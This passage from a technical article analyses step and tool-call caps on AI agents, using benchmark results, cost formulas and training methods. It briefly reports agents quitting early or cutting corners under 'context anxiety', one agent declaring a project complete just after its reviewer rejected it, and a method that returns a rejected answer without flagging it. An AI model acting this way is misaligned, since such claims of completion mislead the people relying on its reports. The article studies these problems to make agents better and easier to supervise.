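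Researchers noticed this pattern early on in coding agents. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 Turbo on 2,294 software issues with a budget of $4 each and concluded that agents "succeed quickly and fail slowly". Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, and unsuccessful ones took a mean of 21. The gap is only approximate, because a few very long runs can raise a mean.

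Yang and colleagues' harness also submitted whatever edits existed when the money ran out, which makes the study an early test of partial results. Runs that submitted before exhausting the budget made up 69.0% of all runs and produced 93.0% of the solved issues. If both percentages refer to the full set, about 710 runs exhausted the budget, and about 20 of those (3%) left edits that passed the tests, compared with about 17% of the runs that submitted in time. Yang and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would add little.

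In *SWE-smith* (2025), more than half of the failed coding runs by SWE-agent-LM-32B, a smaller open model, hit a cost or step limit, often before the agent had changed any source code. But the same model solved 31 issues after 40 or more steps.

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues checked this pattern in three coding agents in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (November 2025). Failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and the set of issues, and varied more in length. Still, 59% to 81% of the failed runs changed the right file, so many were a useful guide to where the fix belonged, even when the fix itself was wrong. Majgaonkar and colleagues suggested that stopping early could save computation on attempts that would fail anyway.

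But task difficulty complicates this comparison, as it did the one by Bai and colleagues. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, controlled for it using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 issues. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But when they compared runs on the same issue, using the 416 issues that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed ones.

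This weakens the case for stopping a run merely because it has lasted longer than most successful ones. It doesn't show that a stopped run would have succeeded with more steps, because the second comparison is between different agents, and the better ones may work more thoroughly. Mehtiyev and Assunção propose watching the agent's first ten steps instead, since agents that read the code before editing it solved more issues. But that correlation is also between agents, so it may not distinguish one agent's successful runs from its failed ones.

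## Long browsing tasks: doubling the limit from 100 to 200 steps

The most direct way to measure how much a cap hurts performance is to give the same agent the same tasks with a higher cap. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.6 on long web tasks. The agent fully completed 44.5% of the tasks with a 100-step cap and 76.5% with a 200-step cap.

### Two hundred tasks on the live web

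Most of the 200 tasks are based on the browsing histories of volunteers in the United States and Britain. Each starts at Google and involves several websites. There are 45 easy tasks, 46 medium and 109 hard. In one easy task, the agent must find a Brussels sprouts recipe, check whether a certain pot comes in light green, and find a video about installing a dishwasher. In one hard task, it must plan a summer trip to all 30 major-league baseball stadiums, with a game, a hotel and a restaurant at each, and write up the plan in an online document.

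Each task has 3 to 12 requirements, with an average of 6.1. A judge model checks each requirement separately against all of the run's screenshots and actions. A run is perfect if it meets every requirement. Human annotators checked 120 of Opus 4.6's runs and agreed with the judge on 92.6% of whole-task verdicts. About one in ten of the runs that the judge marked perfect failed the human check, so the true success rates are probably a little lower than the published ones.

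With the 100-step cap, Opus 4.6 was perfect on 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. It met 68.9% of the requirements on average. Among the imperfect runs, the average was about 44%, somewhat below the 56.2% of subgoals that the capped runs in the WebArena-Lite audit had met at their best. A person taking over one of these imperfect runs would typically have had more than half of the job left.

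Opus 4.6 reached the cap on 39% of the tasks. Its most common failure was to keep gathering information without starting the document or summary the user wanted, which accounts for six of its 12 runs that met no requirements. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 more often stopped too early. In four of its seven runs that met no requirements, it wrote a detailed and correct plan, then stopped after a few steps at most. A higher cap could help only Opus 4.6.

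### What the second hundred steps added

The paper gives the share of perfect tasks at five points, from which the gain per step follows.

| Steps | Perfect at the end | Tasks added | Points gained per step | Share of unfinished tasks completed per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 44.5% | 89 | – | – |
| 101–120 | 50.5% | 12 | 0.30 | 0.54% |
| 121–150 | 59.5% | 18 | 0.30 | 0.61% |
| 151–180 | 67.0% | 15 | 0.25 | 0.62% |
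| 181–200 | 76.5% | 19 | 0.475 | 1.44% |

The fourth column is the slope of the curve. The last column divides the same gain by the number of tasks not yet perfect, which is closer to what an operator needs when a run reaches its cap. This figure rises slightly even where the slope falls, because fewer imperfect tasks remain.

The jump in the last 20 steps may come from the paper's counting method rather than from accelerating returns. At 200 steps, 29 runs (14.5%) hit the cap. Jang and colleagues calculate that the success rate could reach 86.0% if all of these runs eventually succeeded, but adding them to the 153 perfect runs gives 182, or 91.0%. The lower figure is right only if ten of the capped runs are already among the 153 perfect ones. This is possible because an agent can meet every requirement and keep checking its work until the cap stops it, as in one of the Qiushi research runs.

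Ten such runs would also explain the jump. The judge scores a whole run and doesn't record when the agent met each requirement, so the curve presumably counts a run from the step where it ended. All ten would then appear at step 200. Without them, the last 20 steps would have added nine tasks, or 0.225 points a step, which continues the slow decline in the rows above.

The count at 100 steps is also inconsistent. The paper equates 44.5% with 86 of 200 tasks, but 86 would be 43.0%. The success rates by difficulty correspond to 44 easy, 33 medium and 12 hard tasks, or 89 in total, so 44.5% is the correct success rate at the 100-step cap.

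It is harder to tell whether the whole curve comes from one set of runs. The paper describes a single experiment with a 200-step cap and a curve that rises across its full range, so the points from 120 upwards almost certainly come from the same runs. The point at 100 is less certain to come from those runs, because it is identical to the result of the separate 100-step experiment.

The two experiments can't have used the same runs. If the curve comes from a single set, 64 runs became perfect after step 100 and at least 19 others reached step 200 without becoming perfect, so at least 83 were still active after step 100. In the 100-step experiment, only about 78 runs reached the cap. Either both sets happened to produce exactly 89 perfect runs, or the paper reused the 44.5% from its main results. If the paper reused it, the stray 86 may be the long runs' actual count at step 100.

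This doesn't threaten the main finding. Even if the results came from two independent sets of 200 runs, the standard error of the difference would be under five percentage points, and the gain was 32 points. It matters more for working out what would have happened to the individual runs that a 100-step cap would have stopped, which is what an operator would most like to know. If the curve comes from one set of runs, 58% of the tasks that were not perfect at step 100 (64 of 111) became perfect by step 200. Some of those 111 runs had probably ended already, and a higher cap would not have helped them. At least 83 were still active, so the chance that an active run would become perfect within another 100 steps was between 58% and 77%.

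So at step 100 most of the active runs were worth continuing. This was hard to see from the 100-step experiment, where the curves flattened after about 80 steps. The paper's conclusion still describes performance as levelling off with larger budgets, but the 200-step experiment in its appendix shows otherwise for Opus 4.6.

Jang and colleagues offer another argument that the agent was still working productively after step 100. They divide each run's score by its number of steps and average the results, which gives 1.06% with the lower cap and 1.08% with the higher one. This is weak evidence, much weaker than the rising success rate, because short runs dominate the average. A perfect run of 25 steps contributes 4% and a perfect run of 200 steps only 0.5%, so what happened late in the long runs would barely affect the result.

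### The same extra steps with a weaker model

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, also ran for up to 200 steps on 76 of the hard tasks. It completed one by step 100 and no more by step 200. On the same 76 tasks, Opus 4.6's completion rate rose from about 10% at step 100 to 64.5% at step 200. These additional completions were roughly two thirds of all the tasks it gained.

Only eight of the 76 Qwen runs were still going at step 200. The others had ended on their own, so even if all eight had eventually succeeded, there would have been nine successes in total. Jang and colleagues describe these runs as switching back and forth between tabs without finishing any part of the task. For this model, a cap of 100 steps would have saved money without losing any successful runs.

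More steps didn't fix all of Opus 4.6's failures either. On one task, planning a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing one hotel chain's rates for every weekend in May. It never opened the pages for the baseball games it had found, and it used all 200 steps without writing the summary. On another, it opened seven or eight pages about clinical trials, then switched to fetching the data with a script. The script didn't work, the document stayed empty, and the run met none of its seven requirements. On a third, it spent about 175 steps on a single university's graduate programme when the user wanted several compared.

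The hotel rates are probably usable as they stand, if the person can find them in the history. The university run produced thorough notes on one item of a list and nothing on the others. A reminder at step 50 to cover the whole list first would probably have helped that user more than another hundred steps at the end.

### A rule for setting the cap

Suppose S(n) is the share of tasks that an agent finishes within n steps, C(n) is the average cost of a run with that cap, and R(n) is the average harm from unwanted actions. Let V be the amount by which a finished result is worth more than the partial result that the person would otherwise receive, including the time the person would spend completing it. Raising the cap from n to m then pays if

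V · [S(m) − S(n)] > [C(m) − C(n)] + [R(m) − R(n)].

An operator deciding whether to extend a single run that has reached its cap can use the same rule, but replace the difference in S with that run's chance of finishing.

A 100-step run of Opus 4.6 on Odysseys costs about $2.50 and takes half an hour. If every step costs the same, another 100 steps cost another $2.50. If the harness resends a steadily growing history at full price with each step, they cost three times as much as the first 100, or $7.50. At a 58% chance of success, the extension breaks even when finishing the task is worth $4.30 more than stopping, or about $13 in the more expensive case. Many tasks would easily be worth that much, since a person would otherwise have to finish half a day's comparison shopping by hand. The added half hour could matter more than the money if somebody is waiting.

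The harm term is close to zero here because the tasks are designed for browsing and comparing, not purchasing. It would be higher for an agent that can issue refunds. The 64 extra successes came with thousands of extra actions, many of them in runs that still failed, and each action in a failed run adds risk without any benefit.

V is smaller when the partial result is usable, so an operator may reasonably choose a lower cap for compiling a list of suppliers than for moving a database, even if the agent finishes both at the same rate.

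The rule has to compare whole extensions, such as the full 100 extra steps, because an operator who considers only whether the next few steps are worthwhile may stop just before the point where many runs finish.

### Concise, looping and horizon-limited models

Such a point appears in *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published this October. It has 600 tasks in which other agents give the tested agent conflicting or outdated reports. For example, one agent might report that a software release is healthy while a dashboard shows it failing. The tested agent has to look at the evidence, decide which source is right and repair the system. Reference solutions take about ten steps on average and 18 at most, and the standard cap is 20.

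Lai and colleagues ran six models again with higher caps.

| Model | Passed, 20 steps | Passed, 40 steps | Capped at 20 | Capped at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |
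| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |

The two Claude models rarely reach 20 steps, so a higher cap can rescue almost none of their runs. Opus 5 passed about 11 more tasks with 40 steps, but only three of its runs had reached the 20-step cap. The other eight or so gains must come from chance variation between runs or from the model working differently once it was told it had more steps. Small gains in this table therefore don't mean much.

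Gemini 3.8 Flash is horizon-limited: it makes progress but needs more steps than the cap allows. It inspects a lot of evidence before it changes anything, so a low cap stops it before it gets to the repair. Raising the cap from 20 to 30 steps added 6.2 points, going from 30 to 40 added 10.2, and going from 40 to 60 added only 1.5.

The average cost of a success can hide how much the additional successes from a higher cap cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $4.44 per solved task with 20 steps, $4.40 with 30, $3.50 with 40 and $3.71 with 60. Calculated from these averages and the number of tasks solved, the cost of each additional success was about $4.30 between 20 and 30 steps, $1.80 between 30 and 40, and $7.80 between 40 and 60. That last increase in the cap raised the average by only $0.21. By the rule above, an operator who values a solved task at $4 or $5 should set the cap at 40, although at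 $4 the first ten added steps would not pay for themselves.

Lai and colleagues cite Gemini 3.5 Flash as their example of a looping model, one that rereads files and repeats commands. It still gained ten points from the higher cap, so a run that loops can still succeed. However, 44% of its runs hit the cap even at 40 steps, and it passed only 13% of the tasks.

These tests used each model's high reasoning setting, at which Gemini 3.5 Flash spends most of its output on deliberation. On the low setting, it passed 13.5% of the tasks with 20 steps, the same share it passed on the high setting with 40. An operator who saw 89% of the runs hit the cap might raise it, but switching to the low setting would have achieved the same result without more steps.

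According to the paper, looping raised this model's cost per solved task to $8.69 at 40 steps, but the paper lists $39.54 at 20 steps. Together, the two figures imply that the 600 longer runs cost less in total than the 600 shorter ones. They were probably calculated with different prices, so they can't show whether the extra steps were worth the money.

The cap also changed which model scored higher. Gemini 3.7 Flash led its successor by 7.5 points at 20 steps and trailed it by 2.0 points at 40, though the 2.0-point difference could be due to chance. A company that tests models under a tight cap may pick the wrong one for work where it could allow a looser cap.

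GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer in the main comparison, had a 40-step cap from the start. It passed 28.7% of the tasks and reached the cap on only 1.0%. In many failed runs, it stopped on its own without taking the closing steps, such as releasing a locked file or passing a task to another agent. Every model tested missed more than 58% of these closing steps. Raising the cap won't help an agent that stops before reaching it, and a person who takes over should check for locks whether or not the run was capped.

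### When extra calls buy little

*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 102 short research projects. Each project is a series of questions that an agent answers by searching for scientific papers and reading their figures and tables. The agent normally has ten steps per question. If it runs out, it must give a final answer in one extra response, so it can still pass the question after reaching the cap.

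The researchers tested limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 increased the share of projects with every answer correct and sharply reduced the failures caused by the limit, but raising it from 10 to 15 barely changed the success rate.

The benchmark's design partly explains this. All tools are switched off for the final question, which requires the agent to combine the evidence it gathered earlier. GPT-5.2, the best model tested, answered 87.6% of the earlier questions correctly but only 59.4% of the final ones. More tool calls can improve the evidence available for the final question, but not the agent's ability to combine it. Switching the tools back on for that question raised success substantially. The agents needed access to the papers while answering it, and five more calls earlier did not make up for the lack of access.

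Raising the cap helps searches for a single obscure fact, but slowly. *Search More, Think Less* (Chen et al., 2026) describes a search agent, built at the phone maker OPPO, that makes between three and four tool calls per step. It was tested with caps between 50 and 300 steps on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. As the cap rose, the median length of successful runs hardly changed, while the median length of failed runs followed the cap almost exactly. Most failures therefore happened because the agent ran out of steps, not because it gave a wrong answer.

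Extra steps helped these runs only a little. Raising the cap from 100 to 300 steps increased accuracy from 43.6% to 48.6%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 44.6% for the lower cap, which would make the gain smaller.) At most 9% of the questions that the agent had failed became successes, compared with 58% of the unfinished tasks in Odysseys. The average run grew by 90 steps, so each additional correct answer took about 1,800 steps and nearly 7,000 tool calls. In Odysseys, each additional success took at most 173 steps.

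The agent's training may be one reason its failed runs reach the cap. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts, and left out failed runs that had reached the maximum length. This made training more stable, but it also meant the model was never penalised for searching until it ran out of steps. Another agent with the same accuracy might give up much earlier, and its low rate of capped runs would not show whether it could have answered the questions.

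### Signs that a higher cap will help

The share of runs that reach the cap is the easiest thing to check, and it limits how much raising the cap can help. If only 1% of runs are capped, as with GPT-6 Astra, a higher cap can help at most 1% of them. A large gain requires a high share, but a high share doesn't show how large the gain will be. Gemini 3.5 Flash, OPPO's search agent and Opus 4.6 on Odysseys all reached their caps often, and their gains ranged from five points to 32.

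The kind of work that remains is more informative. Opus 4.6 gained most on tasks with many separate parts that it could each do, so every stretch of steps could complete another part. An agent searching for one hidden fact may be no closer to it after 50 more steps. More steps also don't help when the model lacks an ability it needs, such as combining evidence in EpiBench or, for Qwen3.5-9B, finishing any part of the task.

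The length of a competent solution gives a rough starting point for the cap. In CLASHarness, where reference solutions average ten steps, a cap of 20 was generous for Opus 5 but too tight for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did best with four to six times the reference length. The right multiple depends on the model, so an operator who switches models should measure it again.

The most reliable way to choose a cap is to run a sample of real tasks with a limit at least twice as high as the intended one, and record the step where each run finishes. If the agent isn't told its limit, this experiment shows roughly how it would have done under any lower cap. If it is told, each cap needs its own trial, because the agent may plan differently. The sample should also record when the agent completed each part of the task, which the Odysseys curve apparently doesn't show. Otherwise, runs that finished the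 work early and kept checking it will make the last few steps look more valuable than they were.

When a single run reaches its cap, recent verified progress is the best available sign that more steps would help. A run that has completed another requirement in the last 20 or 30 steps is probably worth extending. The New York hotel run would have failed that test well before step 200. A simple check for repeated actions would have missed the problem, because every rate the agent looked up was new information. The operator would have done better to stop the comparison and tell the agent to write the summary from what it had.

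## Search agents that are told, or trained, to keep to a budget

Some agents stop well before their cap, possibly because they don't know how many calls they have left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the BrowseComp benchmark. Their agent had one budget for searches and another for opening pages. When each budget was raised from 30 to 100 calls, the average number of searches per question rose only from 13.77 to 14.24, and accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%. That 2.1-point gain isn't large, given that repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.2 points.

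At the lower budget, only 9.2% of runs used up their searches. In the rest, the agent settled on an answer or gave up. The harness enforced the limits without showing the model how much of its budget remained. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent without this information works the same way whether it has many calls left or few.

### A running count of the calls that remain

The proposed remedy, the Budget Tracker, adds an advisory budget alongside the cap. It only adds text to the prompt, so the model needs no retraining. At the start of a run, the text explains how to work at each budget level. After every tool result, the harness adds how many searches and page visits the model has used and how many remain.

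| Budget remaining | Searches at once | Pages at once | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5, varied | Up to 2–3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3, precise | 1–2 | Fill specific gaps |
| 10–30% | 1 | At most 1 | Check one fact or answer |
| Under 10%, or one tool used up | One search or page in total, if essential | | Answer, or return "None" |

An agent with ten searches might run four at once, leaving 60% of its search budget, and then run two pairs of narrower searches. That leaves two searches to check its best candidate. The harness still ends the run if either budget runs out.

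| Agent | Budget per tool | Correct | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| Ordinary | 30 | 10.5% | 8.0¢ | 76¢ |
| Ordinary | 100 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 6.8¢ | 53¢ |

With a budget of 10, the agent with the tracker was as accurate as the ordinary agent with a budget of 100, at 31% lower cost. But it cost 31% more than the ordinary agent with a budget of 10. Adding the tracker cost about 64 cents per additional correct answer, compared with about $2 for raising the budget from 10 to 100. The agent with the tracker also opened nearly twice as many pages as the ordinary agent with the same budget, which relied more on the snippets in search results.

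The clearest gain at matched cost came from coding. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a cap of 50 tool calls, the tracker raised Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 36.8% to 55.4%. The two versions averaged almost the same number of calls (46.0 and 45.7) and cost (18.5 and 18.9 cents) per task. The ordinary agent's average was so close to the cap that many of its runs must have reached it, presumably before submitting a fix. With a cap of 70, the ordinary agent solved 63.0% of the tasks and the tracker's lead shrank to seven points.

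In a customer-service test, the ordinary agent averaged 6.59 calls per task and did equally well with caps of 30 and 50, so the cap of 50 probably didn't limit it. Adding the tracker at that cap still raised average success from 59.0% to 63.2%, a gain that saving calls can't explain. It may come from chance, since there were only 114 tasks, or from the advice that accompanies the count. The comparisons add the advice and the count together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

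### Planning and checking against the budget

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller method, Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling (BATS), which uses the count to decide when to abandon an approach. It works as follows:

1. The agent sorts the question's clues into broad ones, which can suggest candidates, and narrow ones, which can confirm a candidate. It searches with the broad clues first.
2. It writes a branching checklist and marks each item as pending, done, failed or partly done, along with the calls spent on it. Failed items stay on the list so that the agent doesn't repeat them.
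3. It searches and reads, revising the checklist to fit the remaining budget.
4. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt makes the model compare the answer with each clue and label the clue satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable.
5. If the answer satisfies every clue, the harness stores it and starts a fresh attempt with the remaining calls. If a few clues are unverifiable but the approach is sound and affordable, the agent continues. Otherwise it switches to another approach, taking with it a summary of what it found and what went wrong.
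6. When either budget runs out, a judge model picks one of the stored answers.

With a budget of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary agent. It also used far more of the budget, about 87 searches and 14 page visits, and cost around $1.10 per question, compared with 10 cents for the ordinary agent. A fairer comparison is to run the ordinary agent several times and choose the answer by vote. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, BATS exceeded 37% for about 23 cents a question when it stopped at its first accepted answer, while repeated runs of the ordinary agent cost more than 50 cents a question to do about as well.

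The checks in BATS are the model's own judgements, so passing them doesn't prove that the agent has made progress. They still improved accuracy on BrowseComp when BATS stopped at its first accepted answer. Removing the checking step lowered accuracy from 18.7% to 15.4%, and removing the planning step lowered it to 17.0%.

If no answer passes the check before the budget runs out, BATS returns its last candidate, which may be one it rejected. That makes sense on a benchmark, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, but it would be risky in a handoff. A person would need to know if the answer had failed the check, and would probably find the checklist more useful, since it shows which leads the agent had already tried.

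### Training an agent to make fewer calls

Another approach is to change the model so that it wastes fewer calls. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first measures the waste in 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching, reading files and running code. A judge model classified 68% of the calls as removable.

CARE-PO uses reinforcement learning. The agent makes several attempts at each training question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training starts, another model takes a successful run on each question, reduces it to the essential calls and lists the facts those calls found. The number of essential calls becomes the question's reference budget, B. The score for an attempt is

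R = [c + (1 − c) · b · E] · [1 + 0.5 · tanh(γ(1 − u))],

with u = (S + D)/B + (1 − E).

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, E is the share of the listed facts that the agent found, S is its number of calls, and D is the number of calls that repeat an earlier one. The constant b sets the credit for evidence, and γ sets the penalty for a call. The tanh function rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends.

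The first bracket gives the value of the result. A correct answer is worth 1, and a wrong one earns a little credit for evidence. The second bracket raises or lowers that value by up to half, depending on the cost u. Repeated calls count twice towards u, and missing evidence also adds to it. An agent therefore can't improve its score by skipping the research and guessing wrongly.

One set of weights learns two settings, which the user selects with a tag in the prompt. The low setting penalizes each call more heavily (γ = 1.5) than the high setting (γ = 0.67). Suppose the reference budget is four calls and the agent finds all the evidence, repeats nothing and answers correctly.

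| Calls made | Score, low setting | Score, high setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

A correct answer scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.45, so a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one by using fewer calls.

Ye and colleagues tested the nine-billion-parameter model on 165 GAIA questions with a cap of 20 calls.

| Model | Correct | Calls per question | Runs that reached the cap |
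|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.2% | 8.26 | 15.6% |
| CARE-PO, low | 39.8% | 3.42 | 1.4% |
| CARE-PO, high | 43.8% | 4.44 | 3.4% |

Almost all of the base model's capped runs ended in wrong answers, and these runs account for 58.5% of the calls saved by the low setting. Many of the wasted calls repeated earlier ones. In 17.6% of all the base model's runs, capped or not, the last three or more calls nearly duplicated earlier ones. By contrast, most of Opus 4.6's runs that were still active at step 100 on long browsing tasks could finish with more steps.

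The fall in capped runs would mean little if the agent had just learned to give up sooner. To test for this, Ye and colleagues took the 37 questions that both the base model and the low setting answered correctly in every run. Calls fell by 57.5% on those questions too, so abandoned questions can't explain the whole reduction. But the 37 were probably among the easiest, and the test doesn't cover questions that the trained agent now gets wrong. The judge model classed 21% of the calls removed by the low setting as necessary.

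Other benchmarks provide stronger evidence of stopping too early. On four sets of questions that mostly require two lookups, the trained nine-billion-parameter model did worse than the base model every time. On one of them, 2Wiki, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% in the low setting and 70.4% in the high one. These questions involve few calls that can be cut, but in the low setting the trained model made less than a quarter as many calls as the base model. A larger, 27-billion-parameter model showed no significant loss on these benchmarks and improved on GAIA from 51.3% to 57.4% in the low setting, with half the calls.

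A less careful penalty can make a model almost stop using its tools. The researchers trained the larger model with an earlier method that compares each attempt with the shortest correct one in its group, and by late in training the model was making only 0.01 calls per attempt.

Merely telling the model to economise did not help and may have hurt. When Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the untrained nine-billion-parameter model's prompt, its success rate fell by 4.8 points and its calls rose slightly, from 8.26 to 8.50. The Budget Tracker may have helped where this prompt did not because it updates its count after every tool result, or because Liu and colleagues tested it on larger commercial models.

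### A cap that interrupts a planned sweep

An agent that writes code can make dozens of tool calls in one step by putting a call inside a loop, but a cap on calls per step can cut the loop short. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies how such an interruption interacts with an agent's training. In its main task, the agent inspects 40 to 65 items with hidden properties, records the results in a table and chooses the most valuable set within a weight limit.

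One study trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on example runs in which the variables in its code carried over from one step to the next. It then tested the model both with the variables kept and with a reset that wiped them after each step. The table shows the value of the agent's choice as a share of the best possible value.

| Calls allowed per step | Variables kept | Variables wiped |
|---|---|---|
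| 80 | 77% | 61% |
| 25 | 66% | 7% |

With 80 calls allowed per step, the agent can finish a 61-call sweep in one step, and if a reset then erases the table, the agent can rebuild it in another. It used 4.4 times as many tokens as it did when its variables were kept, but it usually got a reasonable result. With 25 calls allowed, the harness stops the sweep partway, the reset erases the partial table, and the agent starts again from the top of the list. On average, it made 681 inspections but saw only 25.7 different items. It used all 40 steps in 23 of 25 runs, and quadrupling the number of steps didn't help.

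The example runs also had a cap of 25, so only the reset was new to the agent. The prompt told the agent that its variables would disappear, but the agent still worked the way it had learned. Preserving the variables after each interruption recovered only 17% of the lost quality. Naming the surviving variables made the agent restart less often but didn't improve its final choice. Saved state may therefore not be enough to resume a capped run if the agent hasn't learned to continue from it.

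A person could have used the interrupted work better than the agent did. The items the agent had inspected included a selection worth 71% as much as the best possible one, so a saved log of the inspections would have been a useful partial result.

Telling agents about a cap on steps can encourage them to put more calls into each step. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, told agents their cap, enforced it, and looked for the smallest cap at which either of two models completed a task. Of 296 synthetic command-line tasks that a model could solve without a cap, 94% needed no more than three steps. In one dataset, the median fell from five steps without a cap to one step under the smallest cap that still allowed completion. The agents merged their commands into scripts, often without reading any output along the way.

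This saves steps, but it also gives the harness or a person fewer chances to intervene before something goes wrong. An operator worried about harmful actions should therefore cap individual calls too. The experiment records the smallest cap that worked for each task, so it doesn't show how often a tight cap made agents fail.

### Finishing too early

The main objection to telling an agent its limit is that the agent may rush. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. When the model estimated that its context window was nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left, a behavior Cognition called "context anxiety". Fortune (2025) reported that the model's estimates of its remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low. Cognition worked around the problem by turning on a window of one million tokens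 but using only 200,000 of them, so the model had no apparent reason to hurry.

Controlled tests support that developer's observation. In *Lost in Context* (2026), models that showed context anxiety overestimated the tokens a problem would take by about 24%, while those that attempted problems without it underestimated by 19%. The paper suggests that overestimates lead models to declare solvable problems unsolvable. The comparison is consistent with that, though difficulty with a problem could cause a model both to overestimate and to give up.

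Instructions can correct some of this behaviour. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) tested models that could decide when to compress their history. When the prompt said to consider compressing only at 85% of the context budget, most models waited until they were close to that point. Without the instruction, Claude Opus first compressed at a median of 16% of a 128,000-token budget.

Agents can also finish early even when they have ample resources and an accurate count of what remains. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research runs in which the agents could check their tokens, computing power and time at any moment. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the work again. The agents apparently didn't treat unused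 time as a reason to continue. The Budget Tracker, by contrast, tells the agent what to do with a large remaining budget.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict at each step how much more budget they would need, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Skill at this correlated only weakly with general performance (about 0.35), so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at it. Lin and colleagues report that models can learn this skill, which would help with handoffs because an early alert gives a person time to step in before the agent reaches the cap.

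Some developers now build budget information into the model's service, as Anthropic does with task budgets, the token countdown described earlier. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* also introduced history editing and a memory tool alongside Sonnet 4.5, to make long tasks less likely to reach the context window's limit. Neither feature limits the number of tool calls.

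### When to announce the limit, and why to enforce it

Telling an agent its budget is most likely to work better than a silent cap when many runs end just before the agent can deliver its work, as seems to have happened in the coding test with 50 calls. It can also help an agent that stops with most of its budget unused, provided the operator tells it what the remaining calls are for. The evidence favours having the harness update the count after every result over stating the budget once at the start, though even an updated count is worth testing first with a small model.

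Some limits need raising whether or not the agent knows about them. In Xu, Dong and colleagues' *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), 91.5% of the failures that an exact grader scored ended at a limit in the harness. For six of the 21 setups, the worst problem was a cap on the length of each response. Long tool menus lowered success in those setups by 43.7 points under the original cap, and by 2.7 points when the researchers raised the cap sixteenfold.

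Letting agents run past their budget doesn't reliably improve their results. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a stated budget for turning their own abilities into reusable programs that use few resources. The researchers reran the attempts that had run out of budget, keeping the stated budget but turning off the automatic stop. Some improved substantially, but 47 of the 60 attempts still performed worse than the underlying model did on its own, compared with 48 before.

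The cap is still needed because telling an agent its budget works only if the agent responds to it, and a looping agent may not. Even after training with CARE-PO, 1.4% to 3.4% of runs reached the cap. At that rate, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would have 140 to 340 runs that only the harness could reliably stop.

The limit given to the agent can be lower than the enforced one. An agent that can make 50 calls might be told it has 45, so that a small overrun doesn't use up the calls it needs to save its work and release any locks. Cognition's workaround does the reverse and makes the limit look further away than it is. That may prevent rushed work, but the agent has no warning before the real limit, and any account of its work has to come from a forced final answer.

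## Compressing the history in nearly 35,000 coding runs

Coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compress a run's history when it grows too long. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of 13 million sessions with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot from June 2026. These sessions contain 761 million model calls and 95 trillion tokens, or nearly 60 calls per session and about 125,000 tokens per call.

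Sessions in which Copilot compressed the history account for 44.2% of those tokens, according to a summary of the trace in *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). They are presumably a much smaller share of all sessions, because only long sessions need compression. The median compression removed 72.8% of the history, which would reduce 100,000 tokens to 27,200. Satish and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin, ran coding agents nearly 35,000 times to find out how such cuts affect an agent's work.

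### What to remove, when and how much

A harness can shorten a history by several methods:

- Truncation deletes the oldest messages, including the agent's own.
- Clearing replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder but keeps the tool calls and the agent's comments.
- Full summarisation has a model rewrite the whole history as a shorter text.
- Partial summarisation rewrites only the older part and leaves the latest steps word for word.

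A harness can also combine these methods, for example by clearing old outputs and then summarising the rest. In the Texas study, every method left the standing instructions and the user's task intact.

Most harnesses compress when the history passes a set size, but some clear an old output after every step. Satish and colleagues measure how much a compression removes by its depth,

D = 1 − (target size / current size).

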